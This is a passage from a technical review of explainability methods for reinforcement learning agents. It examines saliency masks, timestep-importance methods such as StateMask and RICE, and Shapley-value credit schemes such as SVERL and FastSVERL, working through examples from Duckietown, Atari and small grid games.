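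### The yellow line in Duckietown

The two methods differ more visibly in Duckietown, where the road has a white line on each side and a dashed yellow line in the middle. Masks trained to match actions keep all three. RL-in-RL keeps only the right white line, except when the left white line is the only one in view. The agent is rewarded for driving on the right side of the lane, and because the lane's width is constant, the position of the right line also determines where the others are.

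Yang and colleagues ran four experiments to find out whether the yellow line was "redundant attention". They first removed one line at a time from the road, let the original agent drive, and averaged its return over 100 random seeds. Without the yellow line, the agent earned about as much as before. Without the left white line it earned slightly less, and without the right white line it earned much less.

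Removing a line also creates a road the agent has never seen, so the sharp fall might partly be a reaction to an unfamiliar image. A black patch can likewise disturb a network without hiding anything it needs. This objection applies less to the yellow line, because the agent coped with its removal. That result is good evidence that the agent does not need the yellow line to earn its usual return, at least while the other two lines are visible. But the agent may still have steered differently, since different steering can earn the same return.

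In the next experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line and then applied action matching to it. The resulting masks still highlighted yellow lines. The researchers reason that the new agent's decisions had nothing to do with a feature absent from its training, so the masks must be wrong.

An agent that never saw a yellow line in training may still respond to one, because a network that has learned to detect a white stripe on dark asphalt may well respond to a yellow stripe too. The agent also had no occasion to learn to ignore yellow lines, as an agent trained with one on every road could have. A direct test would freeze the car in one position and compare the steering angles with and without the yellow line in the frame. If the angle changes, the line belongs in the mask, whatever roads the agent trained on.

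Yang and colleagues ran a third experiment to test whether supervised learning, rather than the principle of matching actions, caused the difference. They kept the reinforcement learning set-up but changed the reward to $-D(a, \tilde a)$, so that the mask network had to match actions. The yellow line came back. The action and reward masks also stayed different when the researchers varied the penalty on mask size. This is their most convincing experiment, because it changes only the quantity to match. It shows that the choice between action and reward produces the difference, but it doesn't show that the action masks are wrong. Both training methods produce masks that keep the yellow line when the steering must be preserved, and the simplest explanation is that the line affects the steering.

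The last experiment supports this reading. Yang and colleagues suspected that the yellow line helps the agent locate itself and so repeat exactly the same action. They added two more yellow lines to the road and measured, over 500 steps, how far the actions chosen from masked frames diverged from those chosen from full frames. Compared with the normal road, the divergence was smaller with the extra lines and larger with no yellow line.

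They conclude that attention to the yellow line is a kind of overfitting to identical actions. But if a line improves the match between actions, the agent uses information from that line to choose them. A simpler explanation for the smaller divergence is that the masks keep yellow lines, so on a road with three of them the masked frame contains more of the original picture. Each divergence also compares whole runs, so small early differences in steering can put the two cars in different places, with different views of the road.

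Together, the experiments suggest that the yellow line contributes to the steering but hardly at all to the return, like the centre line in the example of the invented network that moved left by an extra 0.03. Whether the yellow line is redundant depends on what the mask is meant to explain. Yang and colleagues come close to this view when they compare the features found by reward matching to a "safety boundary", the things the agent must see to perform as expected.

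### When the reward comes later

Duckietown gives a reward at every step, but Pong gives one at only 1.36% of steps, or about 22 times in an average game of 1,634 steps. At nearly all the other steps, the two rewards match under any mask, so the penalty on mask size favours an empty mask.

The rare steps with a reward do little to constrain the mask. In Pong, a player scores when the ball leaves the screen, and by then neither paddle can reach it. In Breakout, the ball is usually far above the paddle when it breaks a brick, so the move at that step has no effect on the reward. Almost any mask therefore satisfies one-step matching on almost every frame of these games.

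Yang and colleagues nonetheless count Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders as evidence that RL-in-RL can handle rare rewards, and their Breakout masks do highlight the ball and the paddle. If those masks come from the one-step version, the reward is very unlikely to have produced them. The encoder is a more likely source. It comes from an agent that already tracks the ball, so a decoder can easily highlight the ball even when the training signal is weak.

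A two-step task shows the problem. In the first step, the agent moves to room B or room C. The second step ends the task and gives a reward of 1 if the agent was in B and 0 if it was in C. The frame shows a lamp, and the frozen network sends the agent to B if the lamp is visible and to C if the frame is black.

If we add potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 1 for B and 0 for everything else, entering B gives an immediate reward of 1. Leaving B gives the original reward of 1 minus the potential of 1, which is 0.

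| Reward function | Lamp | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, hiding the lamp leaves the first reward at 0, so one-step matching gives an empty mask. Under the shaped reward, hiding the lamp lowers the first reward from 1 to 0, so the mask has to keep the lamp as long as the size penalty is small. The explanation changes even though the network and the return of every route through the task stay the same. With $K = 2$, hiding the lamp lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, so both explanations keep it.

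The same calculation shows how large $K$ must be in general. Over $K$ steps, shaping adds $\gamma^K \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the sum of rewards in the unmasked run and $\gamma^K \Phi(s'_K) - \Phi(s_0)$ in the masked run, where $s_K$ and $s'_K$ are the states that the two runs have reached. The gap between the two sums therefore changes by

$$\gamma^K \left[\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s'_K)\right].$$

This is zero if both runs have ended or have reached states with the same potential. Otherwise it shrinks only as fast as the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is still 0.90 after 10 steps, the horizon that Yang and colleagues tried in Duckietown. There, the longer horizon produced masks that marked the white lines further ahead. In Pong, where rewards are about 73 steps apart on average, a 10-step horizon would usually contain only zero rewards.

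A long horizon has a different weakness, because the mask covers only one frame. Suppose the ball in Breakout will land in 30 steps and the paddle is five steps from that spot. If the mask hides the ball now, the agent may move the wrong way, but it then sees the full frame again and has 29 steps to cover a distance of six. It still catches the ball, so the return is the same and the smallest mask that preserves it is again empty.

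Hiding the ball on every later frame would remove this chance to recover, but the two runs would soon be in different states, which the one-step episodes were meant to prevent. With a single masked frame and a long horizon, the mask is empty until the agent has no time left to correct a mistake, so it shows more about which moments matter than about which pixels do.

### Masks over time

Some methods look directly for the steps where the agent's action matters. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that outputs 0 or 1 at each step. If the output is 0, the agent's action goes ahead, and if it is 1, a random action replaces it. Steps where a random action does no harm count as unimportant, and a state's importance is the probability that the network outputs 0 there.

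In Pong, the agent can move at random for a while after hitting the ball, because the ball is travelling towards the opponent. Moving at random while the ball is coming back would lose the point. StateMask ranked the frames where the ball is coming back as more important than those where it is travelling away.

The method leaves the frame intact, so it avoids two problems of pixel masks. The agent sees no black patches, and it cannot get information from a mask's outline. Random moves can still lead the agent into unfamiliar positions later in the game.

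Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the agent's expected return from the start of a game, which Cheng and colleagues estimate from 500 games, and let $\bar\pi$ be the same agent with some of its actions replaced. The mask network minimises

$$\left|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)\right|$$

while replacing at least a set share of the actions. The absolute value makes this hard to train. If the network raises the return whenever it is too low and lowers it whenever it is too high, it may swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues derive a substitute objective for which, in theory, the gap shrinks with every update.

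The method queries the agent for actions but does not need its weights or value estimates. It keeps the expected return close to the original, but not exactly the same. Across ten games, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II, the return changed by between 0 and 15%, and by 5.2% on average.

To test whether the important moments really are important, Cheng and colleagues did the opposite. They let the agent play normally up to the stretch of steps that a method ranked highest, forced it to act at random there, and then let it finish the game. The fidelity score, as their later work writes it, is

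$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d$ is the average change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, and $l/L$ the share of the game that the stretch covers. If randomising a tenth of the game costs half of the possible reward, the score is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. StateMask scored higher than three earlier methods in every game. But the test replaces actions with random ones, just as StateMask does in training, which gives it an advantage over methods that define importance differently.

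Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods more practically, by attacking the agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most important. In Pong, attacking the steps selected by StateMask lowered the agent's winning rate by 84.9 points, while attacking the states with the highest value lowered it by only 0.4. This is probably because a state can have a high value even when the next action doesn't matter, such as when a winning shot is already in flight. StateMask's advantage was small in Connect 4, where the winning rate fell by 35.4 points, compared with 33.3 for the runner-up, EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded games.

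Because StateMask preserves the expected total reward, opposite effects can cancel out. If a random action loses a point at one moment and gains a point at another, randomising both leaves the total unchanged, and the network may mark both moments as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation. Moments can also substitute for one another, as duplicated pixels can. If the paddle needs any five of the next ten steps to reach the ball, no single step is essential, and which five the network marks as important is partly arbitrary.

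### A simpler objective and what it assumes

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value. Their mask network simply maximises the return and receives a bonus $\alpha$ for every action that it replaces:

$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, e_t, \qquad e_t = 1 \text{ if a random action replaces the agent's own.}$$

Roughly, the network allows a random action at a step when that action would reduce future reward by less than $\alpha$. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, with fidelity scores similar to StateMask's.

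The change relies on an assumption about the agent. Let $A^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much more return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now than if it follows its policy throughout. The assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The method requires that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own choice. Random actions then cannot raise the return, so maximising the masked return is the same as minimising the gap between it and the original return.

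The assumption must hold in every state. Cheng and colleagues consider it reasonable because a trained agent plays much better than a random one, but that is true of whole games, not necessarily of each state. The Seaquest agent that never learned to surface may violate the assumption. When the submarine is about to run out of air, a random command has some chance of moving it up, and the agent's own command may have none. A network that maximises the return would then replace the agent's action and mark the moment as unimportant, even though the agent was making a fatal mistake.

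Cheng and colleagues had already found signs of this in the 2023 paper. They tested an objective that directly maximised the masked agent's return, and on poorly trained agents its explanations had lower fidelity than StateMask's. The bonus in *RICE* does not remove the incentive to override a bad decision, even though the method is meant for agents that can still improve.

Its purpose is to improve such agents by restarting their training from important moments. In each round, training begins either at the normal start of the game or at the most critical state of a recorded run, and the agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To see whether the choice of moments mattered, Cheng and colleagues kept this procedure fixed and changed only how they picked the states:

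| Task | Before | Random states | States from StateMask | States from RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | 10.30 | 11.72 | 16.28 | 17.03 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.49 | 16.56 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.07 | −20.02 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,662 | 3,664 |

The chosen moments led to clearly better agents than random ones in the first three tasks, but the choice made little difference in Hopper. Restarting only from critical states, without the normal start and the bonus, lowered the driving agent's return to 7.62, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

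These results are evidence that the method finds moments worth practising, which is useful to an engineer. They do not test whether the method explains why the agent acts as it does. Two networks that respond to different pixels but choose the same actions would have the same critical moments.

### Recorded games and teams of agents

StateMask and *RICE* both need a simulator in which the agent can act at random, for the same reason that RL-in-RL needs one. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts them with methods that work from recorded runs. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023), for example, a network learns to predict the return from a video of an episode, and masking then reveals which states the prediction depends on. This needs no simulator, but it explains the predicted return rather than the actual return.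 If the network relies on the displayed score, a frame may be critical to the prediction even though the agent's decisions there did not matter. According to the survey, such methods also depend heavily on the quality of the recordings and are limited in judging states missing from them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) later extended random replacement to teams in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, to find which members matter at each step. Their method, EMAI, gives each agent its own masking agent, which can replace that agent's action with a random one. The masking agents learn together to keep the team's expected reward close to its original level, and they get a small bonus for each action they replace. They have to learn together because an agent's importance depends on its teammates. If two defenders can each stop an attacker,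 either one can act at random, but not both. In seven team tasks, EMAI's fidelity was 11% to 118% higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) adapts StateMask to several agents that share information about the states they have already tested. The masks operate while the agents are still learning, so the method changes the agents as well as explaining them. Maliha and Hougen report better results than StateMask on every measure, but their figures need checking. They give an average reward of 22.5 in Pong, where the game ends at 21 points. They also say their method has the smallest loss of reward after random actions at critical steps, but its losses of 15 to 16% are the largest in their comparison. A method that finds critical steps should produce a large loss, so by these figures *MAGIC-MASK* does best on this test and the description is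 wrong.

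## Crediting the return to what the agent observes

When two features carry the same information, hiding one at a time gives neither any credit, and the smallest mask keeps one of them arbitrarily. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two by averaging over every combination of features.

Beechey and colleagues introduced Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. The framework explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. To explain outcomes, it divides the expected return itself among the features that the agent observes.

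### Dividing a total among players

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who achieve something together should share the credit. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all players and $v(C)$ the total that a group $C$ achieves without the others. The credit of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|\mathcal{F}| - |C| - 1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

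Suppose the players join one at a time in random order. The bracket is how much the total rises when $i$ joins the group $C$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $C$ joined before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the total when $i$ joins.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. A vote needs a simple majority, which no party has alone but any two have together, so the party that joins second always turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party is equally likely to be second, so each gets a credit of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

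The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to $v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the total with all players and the total with none.
- *Linearity*: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in those games.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
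- *Nullity*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three conditions, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but gives credit to players who contribute nothing, so nullity is needed to rule it out.

The four conditions determine how to divide a total, but not what $v(C)$ is. To explain an agent with Shapley values, someone has to decide what the agent would do or earn if it could observe only some of the features.

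### What replaces a hidden feature

In SVERL, the players are the features of one state, such as the arrow and the distance on a road sign. A trained policy takes complete states as input, so it does not specify what happens when a feature is missing. Beechey and colleagues handle missing features using the states that the agent visits. They reject two other options for explaining an existing agent. One is to train a new agent without the feature, but that agent would be solving a different task and might act quite differently. The other is to feed the network a special symbol for "hidden", but the network was never trained to interpret that symbol.

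Let $s_C$ be the visible features of state $s$. Among all the states that match $s$ on these features, let $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ be the share of time that the agent spends in $s'$. For behaviour, the value of a group of features is

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s').$$

Hiding a feature replaces the probability of action $a$ in this state with its average over all states with the same visible features. The resulting policy has the smallest expected squared difference from the original among all policies that use only the visible features.

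For outcomes, the value of a group is an expected return:

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s, \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here, hiding a feature makes the agent act on the averaged probabilities whenever it is in state $s$. In every other state it observes every feature and follows its usual policy. The return changes only if the agent's actions in $s$ change.

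For predictions, the value of a group is an average of value estimates:

$$\hat v_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \hat v(s').$$

Hiding a feature makes the forecast less specific, but the forecast still concerns an agent that sees everything and acts as usual.

### The two road signs

The self-driving car that follows road signs shows how the three kinds of credit differ. The car loses 1 point for each action and earns 10 for reaching the destination, with no discounting. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second sign, which shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. The return is $-2 + 10 = 8$ from the first sign and $-1 + 10 = 9$ from the second.

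A wrong turn lowers the return only at the second sign. At the first, the route to the left is just as short, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, turning right takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

Suppose the car follows the arrow when it can see it and otherwise turns at random, and never uses the distance:

| Quantity | Arrow and distance visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Credit of the arrow | Credit of the distance |
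|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First sign: return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second sign: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second sign: return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Two features can join in two orders. At the first sign, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 whether it joins before or after the distance, so its credit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. The arrow gets no credit for the return there, because the return is 8 in every column. At the second sign, a car that can't see the arrow earns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, or 4 on average. The arrow raises this to 9 in either order, so its credit is 5.

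The arrow has the same influence on the car's behaviour at both signs, and the credits for the return differ only because the turns have different consequences. A formula makes the connection exact. If the agent cannot return to state $s$, the linearity condition gives

$$\phi_i(\tilde v_s) = \sum_a q_\pi(s, a)\, \phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a).$$

A feature's credit for the return is the sum of its credits for the individual actions, each multiplied by the return from that action. At the first sign, the arrow's credit is 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for turning left, and both turns give a return of 8, so the sum is $0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 8 = 0$. At the second sign, turning right gives a return of 9 and turning left gives −1, so the sum is $0.5 \times 9 - 0.5 \times (-1) = 5$.

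The credits for predicting the return differ from the earlier ones. An observer who knows only that the car is at one of the two signs predicts a return of 8.5. At the first sign, seeing either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign and lowers the prediction to 8, so each gets a credit of −0.25. At the second sign, each gets 0.25. The arrow to the right gets a negative credit because the car meets it only when still far from its destination.

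### Explaining a value estimate

Before SVERL, several researchers applied Shapley values to agents' value estimates, including those of agents that control power grids and traffic lights. Beechey and colleagues show that the results explain a prediction and cannot be used to explain the return.

One of their examples, Gridworld-A, is a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom row, loses 1 point with each move, and earns 10 for reaching the top row. The best move is north from every square. The value of moving north is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row, and the agent spends equal time in both, so the average is 8.5. At the bottom left, seeing the vertical coordinate $y$ lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate $x$ is visible. Therefore, $y$ gets a credit of −0.5.

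Yet hiding $y$ would not change the agent's actions or its return. The agent moves north wherever it is, so its return from that square is 8 whichever features it observes. SVERL therefore gives both coordinates zero credit for the return. The −0.5 still correctly explains the estimate, since the bottom row is further from the goal, but it does not mean that $y$ hurts the agent's performance.

In noughts and crosses the error goes the other way. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position it meets has a value of 0. Suppose the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. None of the nine squares gets any credit for the value estimate, because none of them changes it. For the return, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because the agent would be less likely to block if it couldn't see them.

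A clue can help the agent and also lower the prediction of its return. Beechey and colleagues show this in a small version of Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden code and receives a clue after each guess. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess. The hidden code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The clue is that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it rules out a useless guess. But its credit for the prediction is strongly negative. If no letters had been correct, only BB would have been left, so the agent can expect a lower return after the clue it got.

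Credits for predictions can also match the agent's behaviour closely. In a dice game, the agent may re-roll either or both of two dice, after which the game ends with probability 0.5 and gives 1 point if the sum is at least 10. When the dice show 3 and 6, the 3 gets a credit of −0.22 for the predicted return and the 6 gets 0.23. The best policy re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. In all 36 positions, a die has negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Credit matches behaviour here because the agent can re-roll any die that lowers its predicted return. In Gridworld-A, the agent cannot change its starting row and can only leave it in the usual way.

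Explaining the policy also leaves out part of what determines the return. Gridworld-C is a grid in which the best move is usually north but sometimes east or west. In one square where north is best, seeing $x$ contributes more to the probability of north than seeing $y$ does. But seeing $x$ also makes the worst move, east, more probable, so the two coordinates get equal credit for the return. In another square, they get equal credit for the probability of north, but $y$ gets more credit for the return because seeing $x$ alone makes west, the worst move there, more probable.

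The formula that weights behaviour credits by action values accounts for these differences. A feature's credit for the best action doesn't show which other actions became less probable. Shifting probability to the best action raises the expected return more when it comes from a disastrous move than when it comes from one that is nearly as good as the best.

### The assumption about behaviour

SVERL's explanation of the return contains an explanation of behaviour, because it depends on how the agent would act with features hidden. In the road-sign example, suppose a second car can use either the arrow or the distance and guesses only if it sees neither. With both visible, it takes the same turns and earns the same return as the car that uses only the arrow. But it would act differently with the arrow hidden, so the credit for the return at the second sign is 2.5 for the arrow and 2.5 for the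 distance, instead of 5 and 0.

The return alone cannot decide between these explanations. Someone has to find out, or assume, what the car does when a clue is missing.

SVERL's averaging rule gives the answer for the second car even when it is applied to the first. The car passes only two signs, so if the arrow is hidden and the distance is 10 miles, the only matching state is the first sign, where the car turns right. Under the rule, a car without the arrow therefore still turns right with certainty. The distance gets half the credit, even if the network's weights for it are all zero.

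This is a known property of conditional hiding, which fills in the missing features with values that occur together with the visible ones. The alternative, marginal hiding, fills them in from a randomly chosen state, regardless of the visible features, and runs the policy on the combination:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\, \pi\big(a \mid s_C,\, s'_{\bar C}\big).$$

Here $s'_{\bar C}$ is the part of the randomly chosen state that replaces the hidden features. If the arrow is hidden at the first sign, the car receives a distance of 10 miles and an arrow that points right half the time and left half the time. A car that follows only the arrow then turns right half the time, so the arrow gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets 0. With marginal hiding, a feature that the policy never uses always gets zero credit.

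The drawback is that the car receives signs that do not exist, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles. These signs give contradictory instructions to the car that can use either clue, and its rules don't determine which way it turns. A real network would output something, but that output might be due only to the input being unlike anything in its training. Black patches on an Atari frame cause the same problem.

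Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional hiding for this reason. They add that the guarantee for unused features matters little in practice, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. This second argument is weak because conditional hiding can give half the credit to a feature that the network hardly uses, so the error remains when the weights are small instead of zero.

The two kinds of hiding are better understood as measuring different things. Conditional credits measure how much a feature reveals about what the agent will do in the situations it normally meets. A passenger who could see only the distance on each sign could predict every turn, and the credit for the distance reflects this. Marginal credits are closer to measuring what the network itself responds to.

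Conditional hiding can miss differences between networks like the 82 taxi networks that Gross and colleagues could not tell apart. The averaging rule uses only the states an agent visits and the actions it takes there, so if the networks agree on both, they get the same credits, however different their weights are. The credits therefore explain the policy only in situations that arise in the original task, and they do not show that the networks will diverge when the task becomes longer.

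### How long a feature stays hidden

The return also depends on how long a feature stays hidden. SVERL hides it on every visit to the state being explained. In another gridworld, the agent has to move east once from its starting square and then north three times, for a return of 6. If it tries to move north from the start, it stays where it is and loses 1 point. The agent moves north from most of the squares it visits, so with both coordinates hidden it chooses north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. On average it wastes six moves before it leaves the starting square, which lowers the return to 0.

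Seeing $y$ alone raises the probability of east to 1/3, so the agent wastes two moves on average and its return is 4. Seeing $x$ is enough to identify the square. The credits are

$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6 - 0) + (6 - 4)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4 - 0) + (6 - 6)\big] = 2.$$

Suppose instead that the features stay hidden for only one step. A wrong move then loses the agent only one point, because at the next step it sees its position. The return with nothing visible rises from 0 to 5.14, and the return with $y$ alone rises from 4 to 5.33. The credits fall to 0.76 for $x$ and 0.10 for $y$, so $x$ gets eight times as much as $y$ instead of twice as much. The policy and the reward function are the same in both calculations.

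Partial information can also make the agent play worse. In the next square, where north is the best move, seeing $y$ alone lowers the probability that the agent moves north from 6/7 to 2/3, because the starting square has the same $y$. The coordinate gets negative credit for the return there, although the agent plays perfectly when it sees both coordinates.

In Breakout, the agent almost never sees exactly the same stack of frames twice in a game, so hiding a feature on every visit to one state would usually mean hiding it once. As with RL-in-RL over a long horizon, the agent could usually recover from one bad move, so the ball would get almost no credit for the return.

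Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which hides a feature in every state, so the agent cannot recover. Averaged over the states the agent visits, the global credits in this gridworld are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. These credits measure how much the agent's performance depends on each coordinate in general, but not why it made a particular move.

### Reading the credits

Even exact credits for the return can be hard to interpret without the credits for behaviour. Minesweeper is an example. The player opens squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines, and each opened square shows how many mines are next to it. Beechey and colleagues used a 4 by 4 grid with two mines, which has about 175,000 states. Many of the visible numbers located one mine, but only one number located the other, and that number received the most credit for both the action and the return.

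In one position, the two unopened squares with mines under them had negative credits for the return. The researchers suspected that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this by computing each unopened square's credit for the probability that the agent opens that same square. These credits were positive, as they expected. The credits for the return could not have shown this effect on their own.

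A correction to the 2023 paper is a stronger reason for caution. In a taxi game, the researchers had reported that $y$ contributed much more to the return than $x$. They explained that seeing $y$ keeps the taxi from trying to pick up its passenger in the wrong place, which carries a penalty of 10 points. They later found that they had swapped the two values. They maintain that the explanation was not entirely wrong but considered only some combinations of features. A convincing explanation of a credit is therefore poor evidence that the credit is right, because even the method's designers found one for the wrong numbers.

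### Learning the credits instead of computing them

Calculating the credits exactly means going through every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The 16 squares of the small Minesweeper grid have 65,536 subsets, and each one requires an average over the states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate the credits instead.

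For behaviour, one network learns what the agent would do with features hidden. It receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and it learns to predict the action probabilities for the complete state:

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s, C; \beta)\big|^2.$$

It cannot always succeed, because states that look the same with some features hidden may call for different actions. If the agent turns right in one such state and left in another, and visits both equally often, the best prediction for "right" is 0.5, which is the average SVERL needs. The agent never receives the special value, so the objection to feeding it placeholders does not apply.

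A second network outputs the credits of all the features in a state. Its training makes the credits of any group of features add up to the change which that group produces:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s, a; \theta)\Big|^2.$$

The training draws groups with probabilities based on the weights in Shapley's formula. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features so the credits add up to the right total.

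Explaining outcomes requires another network, because each combination of a state and a set of hidden features defines a different policy with its own return. This network takes the state and the hidden features as extra inputs and learns the returns of all these policies together. It can be trained on new games or on games the agent has already played.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact values on Mastermind-222, a small version of the game with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared errors for the action probabilities, the returns and the credits for the return were all below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, so the bound is reassuring for large credits but less so for small ones. A network that learned from another network's estimates was also less accurate than one that learned from exact values, which shows that errors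 accumulated.

For behaviour, the researchers avoided some of this by drawing one matching state at random for each update and using the agent's action probability there, instead of training a network to estimate the average probability. The random errors average out during training. The method halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact averages.

They also tested whether the estimates stay accurate while the agent is still learning. With one or two updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent, the error rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved. With ten or more, it stayed fairly low throughout.

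In larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features and up to at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, Beechey and Şimşek estimated credits for behaviour only. Training took about as many updates with 36 features as with 24. But nobody can compute the exact credits at this size, and a low training loss shows only that the second network's outputs are close to the first's, which may be wrong. In one position, the estimated credit was highest for recent guesses that together determined the remaining possibilities, and almost zero for an older guess that had become redundant. These credits are plausible, but the swapped taxi values also looked plausible, so this is weak evidence that the credits are correct. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

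### From game boards to pixels

A DQN's input contains nearly 800 times as many numbers as the largest Mastermind game has features. FastSVERL never lists every subset of features, so the number of subsets is less of an obstacle. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the amount of training needed depended mainly on the number of states, and adding features had little effect when the number of states stayed the same. But Atari games also have an enormous number of states.

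Another problem is that the averaging rule requires visited states that match the visible features exactly, and a few hundred pixels can be enough to single out one frame in the agent's record. Under conditional hiding, any patch that identifies the frame also identifies the action. The displayed score could then get as much credit as the ball, even if the network ignores the score. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the distribution of states, which could fill in the gaps between recorded ones. Beechey and colleagues propose assigning credit to groups of features. In Breakout these could be the ball, the paddle and the bricks, but the researcher would have to define the groups.

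*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) applies Shapley values to Atari by changing the features. It uses a convolutional network to compress the stack of frames into 16 numbers and divides the credit among them. It explains only the policy's output. The goal is to replace the policy network with a simple model that people can follow, such as a decision tree.

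The method extends SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao designed for tasks with two actions. For each state, it lists the Shapley values of all the features, then groups these lists into as many clusters as there are actions. It looks for a boundary point between each pair of clusters, where the agent should be undecided between two actions. SILVER inferred the actions from the positions of the clusters, but with many actions a point can lie close to several clusters. Qian and Zhao instead trace each boundary point back to a game state and look up which action the trained policy takes there. They then fit the tree to these labelled states.

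Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so the simple model has to learn the whole game from 36 examples. One path through a resulting tree outputs action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Anyone can follow this rule, but it does not show whether feature 12 has anything to do with ghosts. The explanation uses only compressed numbers, so a reader still needs something like a saliency map to learn what on the screen affects them.

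The method also has a problem with policies that output a single action, because it averages the actions as if they were quantities. This is harmless with two actions coded as −1 and 1, where the average is equivalent to a probability. But with nine actions, the average of actions 2 and 8 is action 5, which may be an unrelated joystick command. Beechey and colleagues had pointed out that such averages are meaningless for discrete actions and used action probabilities instead.

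*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points. It runs the trained policy for 1,000 episodes, records every state and action, and fits the simple model to all of them. Decision trees generally did better than linear or logistic regression. The Shapley values now only describe how the policy depends on the 16 features. They no longer influence which states the model learns from, so the tree would be the same without them.

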